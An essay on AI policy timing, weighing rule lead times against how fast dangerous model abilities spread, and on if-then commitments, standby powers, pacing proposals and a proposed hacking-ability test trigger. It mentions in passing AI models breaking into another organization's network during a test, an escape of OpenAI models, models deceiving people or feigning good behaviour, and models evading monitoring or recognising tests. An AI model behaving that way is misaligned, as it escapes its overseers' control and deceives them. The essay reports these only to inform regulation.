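### How late a rule would be

If a government waits for the first demonstration of an ability and decides to make a rule that day, the rule applies after a lead time L. The ability spreads to anyone who wants it after a time D. The rule is therefore late by L − D, counted from when the ability has spread.

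For a frontier model, a reasonable estimate of D is the time open-weight models need to catch up with closed ones, since anyone can download an open-weight model. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

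Recent laws provide values for L. California's SB 53 applied about 12 months after its introduction in January 2025, and New York's RAISE Act will apply about 18 months after the legislature's vote. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied 52 months after the Commission first proposed the AI Act.

| Lead time of the rule | Late, if the ability spreads in 3 months | Late, if it spreads in 6.5 months |
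|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months | 5.5 months |
| 18 months | 15 months | 11.5 months |
| 52 months | 49 months | 45.5 months |

The EU's figure overstates the delay, because the 2021 proposal did not contain these duties. Counted from the French proposal of May 2022, the delay is 39 months, which is still far too long.

For example, Anthropic announced the hacking skills of its Mythos model in early April 2026, so on Epoch AI's estimate open models would have reached a similar level around late October. If Congress had started on a law that April and moved as fast as California, the law would apply in April 2027.

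The value of D is uncertain. Mozilla measures the gap by the length of the tasks that models can complete and gets about 4.4 months. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. Task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, though closing it may be harder than narrowing it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that any single set of benchmarks gives a distorted history of the gap, because each benchmark belongs to a particular period.

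Some dangers don't depend on how widely a technology is used. The OpenAI models that broke into another organization's network did so during a test, when nobody outside the company could use them. For this kind of harm, D is zero, so if regulators start writing a rule after the first incident, it will be late by its full lead time.

Governments can also act faster than the table suggests if they already have the power. The Commerce Department's letter took two Anthropic models offline within hours. Officials also got time to assess GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI to delay its public release, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #77*). But the letter's legal basis was doubtful and the request had none, so neither can reliably replace a rule.

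If a rule takes 12 months to put in place and a dangerous ability spreads within three months of being demonstrated, a government has to start nine months before the demonstration to be on time. A government that waits for the demonstration will be late. This calculation covers only one ability at a time, and the first is the hardest to regulate in time. A late law still has some use, since it will already be in force when the next dangerous ability appears.

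Kolt and colleagues compare the problem to deciding when to close borders in a pandemic. Closing them works best early, when officials know least, and by the time they know more the disease may have spread too far to contain. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as evidence accumulates. The comparison fits AI models that anyone can copy much better than it fits technologies such as robotaxis, which spread only as fast as companies can build cars and open depots.

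### What acting too early costs

A rule written early can cover the wrong things. The compute thresholds set in 2023 may miss models that gain their abilities after initial training, and the EU's first draft of its AI Act classified systems by intended use shortly before general-purpose chatbots arrived.

A rule can also protect the companies it was meant to restrain. If compliance costs $1 million a year, a developer with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while one with $5 million spends 20%, so the large developer may come to like the rule.

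Of the harms early rules can do, lost benefits are the hardest to see. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers. Waymo's own figures imply about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. A rule that left 100 million of those miles to human drivers would therefore lead to about 310 more injury crashes. Regulators could not have made this calculation before 2023. Early restrictions are risky because they can prevent the driving that would have shown them to be unnecessary.

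Eguiluz and colleagues reply that regulation often makes a technology more useful. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had a one in 25,000 chance of a fatal accident on each departure. The risk is now about one in 29 million in the United States or the EU. They credit much of that improvement to safety rules. Better engines, radar and training also helped, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the rules, but they make it hard to argue that strict rules held aviation back.

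The harm done by a mistaken early rule depends on how long the rule lasts. NIH could loosen its rules on gene splicing within three years because it had written them itself. Parliament took ten years after Benz's patent to exempt cars from a law meant for traction engines. The Commission needed about eight months to get the AI Act's high-risk rules postponed.

### When waiting is better

Let p be the chance that a danger is real. If it is real, a late rule lets through some harm, H, that an early rule would have prevented. If it is not, an early rule imposes a cost, C, for nothing. Waiting is better when

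p × H < (1 − p) × C

Nobody knows p for the worst dangers of AI, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that such estimates mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. But without estimating p, a government can still calculate how high it would have to be to justify acting early, which is anything above C ÷ (C + H). If the preventable harm (H) is 19 times the cost of a needless rule (C), acting early is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%.

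If a government can have a rule ready before an ability spreads, so that L is smaller than D, it can wait for the evidence and still act in time. H is then close to zero, and waiting is better however likely the danger is. This is roughly the case with self-driving cars. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, and six years later its cars still served only some American cities. A regulator could watch them fail at construction zones and school buses and then write a rule before the cars reached most of the country. Permits also let California take the cars off freeways, whereas nobody can withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

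For frontier models, L has been much larger than D, so the answer depends on C. C is small for reporting duties, so the case for waiting is weak for them. It is much larger for a ban on releasing certain models or a fixed performance standard, so for those a government needs either stronger evidence or an easy way to correct mistakes.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models competing AI companies to show when rules become excessive. A company that skips precautions works s times as fast but loses everything if a disaster happens, which has probability r. Skipping precautions is therefore worth s × (1 − r) times as much as taking them, and the companies as a group do better with precautions only if r is greater than 1 − 1/s. For example, if skipping precautions makes development 25% faster, the risk of disaster must exceed 20%. Below that, requiring precautions slows development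 by more than the added safety is worth.

Without rules, however, the racing companies in this example take precautions only when the chance of disaster is above about 73%, because each fears losing the whole prize to a faster rival. Rules therefore help when the chance is between 20% and 73%. The calculation counts only the companies' own gains and losses. Including harm to everyone else would lower the 20% limit, possibly by a great deal, and leave fewer cases in which waiting is better.

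## Ways to prepare rules in advance

A rule comes too late if putting it in place takes longer than a dangerous ability takes to spread. Governments can do little about how fast abilities spread, but they can put rules in place faster by settling time-consuming questions early, such as which ability would justify a restriction and which official would decide that a model has it. The tools for doing this differ mainly in how much a government must know when it sets them up.

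### If-then commitments

The simplest tool is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if one of its models has a certain ability, it will delay the model until certain protections are in place. The people who write the promise have to know which ability would be dangerous and which protections would contain it, but they don't have to agree on when the ability will arrive. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in thirty years can therefore support the same text.

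By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed commitments of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write them. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, describes how these commitments work. The developer names an ability in advance, such as helping people with a basic technical background make and use a biological weapon. It can then ask novices to carry out the main steps of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without it, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

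These commitments have changed what companies do. One led Anthropic to tighten its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In autumn 2026, the company said it had reached another of its thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up its own research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

The weakness is that the company making the promise also runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the promise. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause in 2026, partly because its rivals had not made the same promise.

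*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to the past by imagining a promise made in 2020 to pause development if AI models appeared to deceive people or feigned good behavior. Models have since done this or come close, and development has continued. Because no disaster followed, the condition may have been a bad choice. But the example shows how easily people reinterpret a vague condition once acting on it becomes burdensome. California's SB 53 solves part of the problem by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though it lets them choose their own thresholds.

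### Standby powers

A legislature can also give an official a power now that can be used only if a stated condition arises. American drug law is a useful model. Banning a drug normally takes a scientific review by the health department and a full rulemaking. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general skip most of this and ban a substance temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general must consider how people abuse the drug and what risk it poses to public health, and must give 30 days' notice. The ban now lasts two years, can be extended by one, and lapses unless the government finishes the ordinary process in that time. The temporary power let Congress prepare for a kind of harm without knowing which drugs would cause it.

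The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily banned MDMA, or ecstasy, in 1985. Appeals courts later threw out convictions because the attorney general had never formally given the DEA the power to issue such bans. In 2016 the agency announced a temporary ban on kratom, a plant that people take for pain, but dropped the plan within two months, after public protests. Because chemists escaped bans on single drugs by changing a molecule slightly, the DEA banned a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl in 2018. Congress extended that order several times before making the ban permanent in 2025.

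Each of these problems also arises with AI. A law has to say exactly who holds the power, and it should define its target by what a model can do, because a developer can rename or slightly retrain a model as easily as a chemist can alter a molecule. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills would give the commerce secretary such a power. Without one, officials in June 2026 stretched an export law to cover two Anthropic models and published no reason.

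An official with a standby power to halt a product on suspicion could also use it against a company the government dislikes, so the law should require a published finding and an expiry date. The power works only before a developer releases a model's weights.

### Reporting and testing duties

Regulators need the least advance knowledge to write reporting duties, because the purpose of these duties is to provide it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* values California's SB 53 for this reason, but finds that the state still needs more people and organizations able to evaluate models, more complete information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

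It is hard to choose what companies should report. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A government could require companies to report these figures without deciding whether any of them is too high. After a year or two, officials would know the normal range and could set a limit with some confidence.

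Voluntary disclosure gives regulators less evidence than a legal duty could. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but a law could address it by requiring companies to send the confidential evidence to a government office, as the FDA receives trial data that a company's competitors never see.

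A reporting duty fails if nobody reads the reports, or if the law defines incidents so narrowly that near misses go unreported, as with the theft of model weights under SB 53.

### Staged permission

Under staged permission, regulators give operators more freedom as they build a safety record. The FAA's drone waivers and Utah's pilot programs for prescribing work this way, but the best-developed example is probably the rule on twin-engine airliners. From 1953, American rules required these planes to stay within an hour's flight of an airport at single-engine speed. The FAA began to allow two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, for planes and airlines with good enough records. The limit on in-flight engine failures was about one per 20,000 hours of engine running for two-hour approval, and about one per 50,000 for three-hour approval. An airline normally needed a year's experience at two hours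 before it could fly at three.

The FAA had to know which failure mattered and how to count it, and it had to be able to withdraw permission. Engines fit these conditions well because a shutdown is easy to recognize and one hour of cruising is much like another. AI models fit them less well because developers replace a model every few months, which raises the same problem as software updates in self-driving cars. A thousand harmless conversations are also weak evidence of what a model would do for a skilled attacker.

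A form of staged release has worked for frontier models. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners first, so they could look for flaws in their own systems while few attackers had the model. Releasing a model to partners, then to paying customers, and finally as downloadable weights would leave the only irreversible step until last. Staged release does not address accidents inside the company, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, unless the stages begin with internal use.

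### Built-in revision

Any rule written early will contain mistakes, so the law should say how to correct them. One way is to let an agency change the details without a new law. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold for the most capable models, and the change takes effect if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Even this quick procedure takes about as long as the best open-weight model takes to catch up with the best closed one. In California's weaker version, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

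Expiry dates put the burden of renewal on the people who want to keep a rule, but a good rule can lapse because of politics. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban expire. A mandatory review is safer because the rule stays in force while officials study it, but a legislature can ignore the review. Expiry therefore suits strict emergency measures, where keeping a mistaken rule would do serious harm, and review suits lighter ones such as reporting duties.

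A legislature can also start with broad principles and add detail later. Schuett and colleagues recommend first requiring developers to follow high-level principles, such as making their systems safe and secure, under close oversight by regulators and outside experts, then adding specific rules as practices settle. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles, however, give most of the power to whoever interprets them. That is acceptable only if the regulator understands the technology well enough to disagree with the companies, so Schuett and colleagues also call for governments to build that expertise urgently.

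### Standing expertise

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States founded its own body soon after Britain did, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, but both employ people who know how to test one. Hiring such people can take longer than writing a rule.

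When Mythos appeared, the British institute already had a simulated computer network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. According to *How good is Mythos?*, an early version of the model became the first to complete all 32, in at least one of ten attempts. A government without such a test would have had to rely on the company's description of the model.

Both institutes depend on the companies' consent and their own governments' support, and they compete with the companies for staff. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's emergency services office. Higher government salaries would help, as would a legal right of access, which would make the work more worthwhile.

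### The dispute over what to measure

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worry about a loop in which each model helps build a stronger one faster than people can check it. In November, Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers would turn to a flawed version if nobody prepared a better one.

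Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and published a more specific plan on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

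A waiting period is easy to check, because an inspector needs only two dates and the company's records of what the model did between them. Its effect is probably modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model of how AI might automate its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has suggested that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by one year would require a wait of almost six months per model. The exact figures deserve little trust because they come from one model of a process that nobody has seen, but the reason for the small effect is sound.

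Regulators also need to settle definitions while they wait. Lorica (2026), a skeptic of new AI laws, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and who would decide that a model is safe enough for the work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a partial answer for a related limit on the computing power companies spend making models more capable. They would count doubtful cases as capability work, because companies will relabel it as something else whenever they can.

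OpenAI prefers to limit the models themselves. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Their suggested measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The calculation uses the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

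loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigns the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 in three cases, its loss is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15, so its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's private code, which the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7) and had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) when models began solving open problems in mathematics.

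The measure is useful because a company knows it as soon as the main training run ends, before the model can do much. The measure also reflects better training methods, which a compute threshold misses.

The reply came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability:

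| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both reasoning models. A rule that stopped models once their loss fell below a set level would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the same pattern over a longer period, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity although they came out almost three years apart.

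Companies could also easily game this number. Suppose a model's loss is 0.75, just below a permitted minimum of 0.76, on a file that its software cuts into 1,200 tokens. If the company cut the same file into 1,000 longer tokens and the model's total uncertainty stayed the same, the loss would rise to 0.9 and the unchanged model would be permitted again. Measuring loss per character would prevent this, but companies could still alter the training mix or the test format. Each company also tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves.

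Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be a more dangerous route. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress that route could supply. Open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%), measured on Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks. On that estimate, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over to the leading companies, which might put far more effort into later training if a cap left them no other way to improve.

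Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's general ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to game but also harder to enforce, because companies could dispute each part. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. Any result is also harder to trust if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

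The evidence so far suggests that perplexity would work better for choosing which models to test than for limiting them directly. A company could be required to submit a model for testing if its perplexity were low enough, as it is now if the model passes a compute threshold. Any restriction would then depend on the test results. Someone outside the company would also need to check the reported perplexity, and OpenAI's proposal does not include such a check.

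### A worked trigger for hacking ability

If Congress wanted a rule in place before the next model with hacking skills like those of Mythos, the law would first have to specify which models to test. It could cover any model that is above the existing compute threshold or has a lower loss than any model the company had trained before, and require the company to notify CAISI before using the model internally.

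CAISI would run the test on an unpublished simulated network similar in length to the British one. The company would have to supply a version of the model that doesn't refuse hacking requests, because attackers often find ways around refusals. The law would specify in advance that the trigger is met if the model completes the whole attack at least once without human help.

The law should require 50 attempts when testing a model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts only 40% of the time, but in 50 attempts it would do so 92% of the time. A 5% success rate is dangerous because an attacker can easily retry. The test doesn't measure whether the model matches a human expert. Anthropic reported that Mythos finished a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but a model that needed a hundred attempts to do the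 same would still worry the company under attack.

CAISI's director would declare the result within five working days and publish the finding, leaving out details that would help attackers or let developers train for the test. Giving the decision to a technical official and fixing the pass mark beforehand would leave less room for favoritism than the June 2026 order does, under which the NSA's director applies a classified benchmark.

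The duty would follow automatically. For 90 days the company could share the model only with vetted organizations that defend networks, could not publish its weights, and would have to keep it offline during its own tests. To end the restriction sooner, it would have to show that its safeguards stop independent testers from using the model for attacks. CAISI could renew the restriction once, for a total of 180 days, slightly less than the six to seven months open-weight models need to catch up in hacking. After that, attackers would have similar tools anyway, and the restriction would mostly hurt the company's customers.

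A company could appeal within ten days by arguing, for example, that the simulated network was faulty or that the testers had helped the model. A panel of outside experts would order a second test on a different network, perhaps run by the British institute, and decide within three weeks. The restriction would stay in force during the appeal, because a wrongly delayed release would lose the company some weeks of sales, while a wrongly permitted one may be impossible to undo. The company could then go to a federal court, but only to argue that CAISI had broken its own rules. If only companies could appeal, the system would lean toward leniency, so a state attorney general or an employee of the company should also be able to ask the panel to review a negative result.

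The trigger could still be wrong. The simulated networks that Anthropic described contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model could pass the test and still fail against a well-defended bank. A model that fails the test could be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover, such as writing messages that trick employees into giving up their passwords. CAISI would have to replace the network regularly and publish how often the test results matched later incidents.
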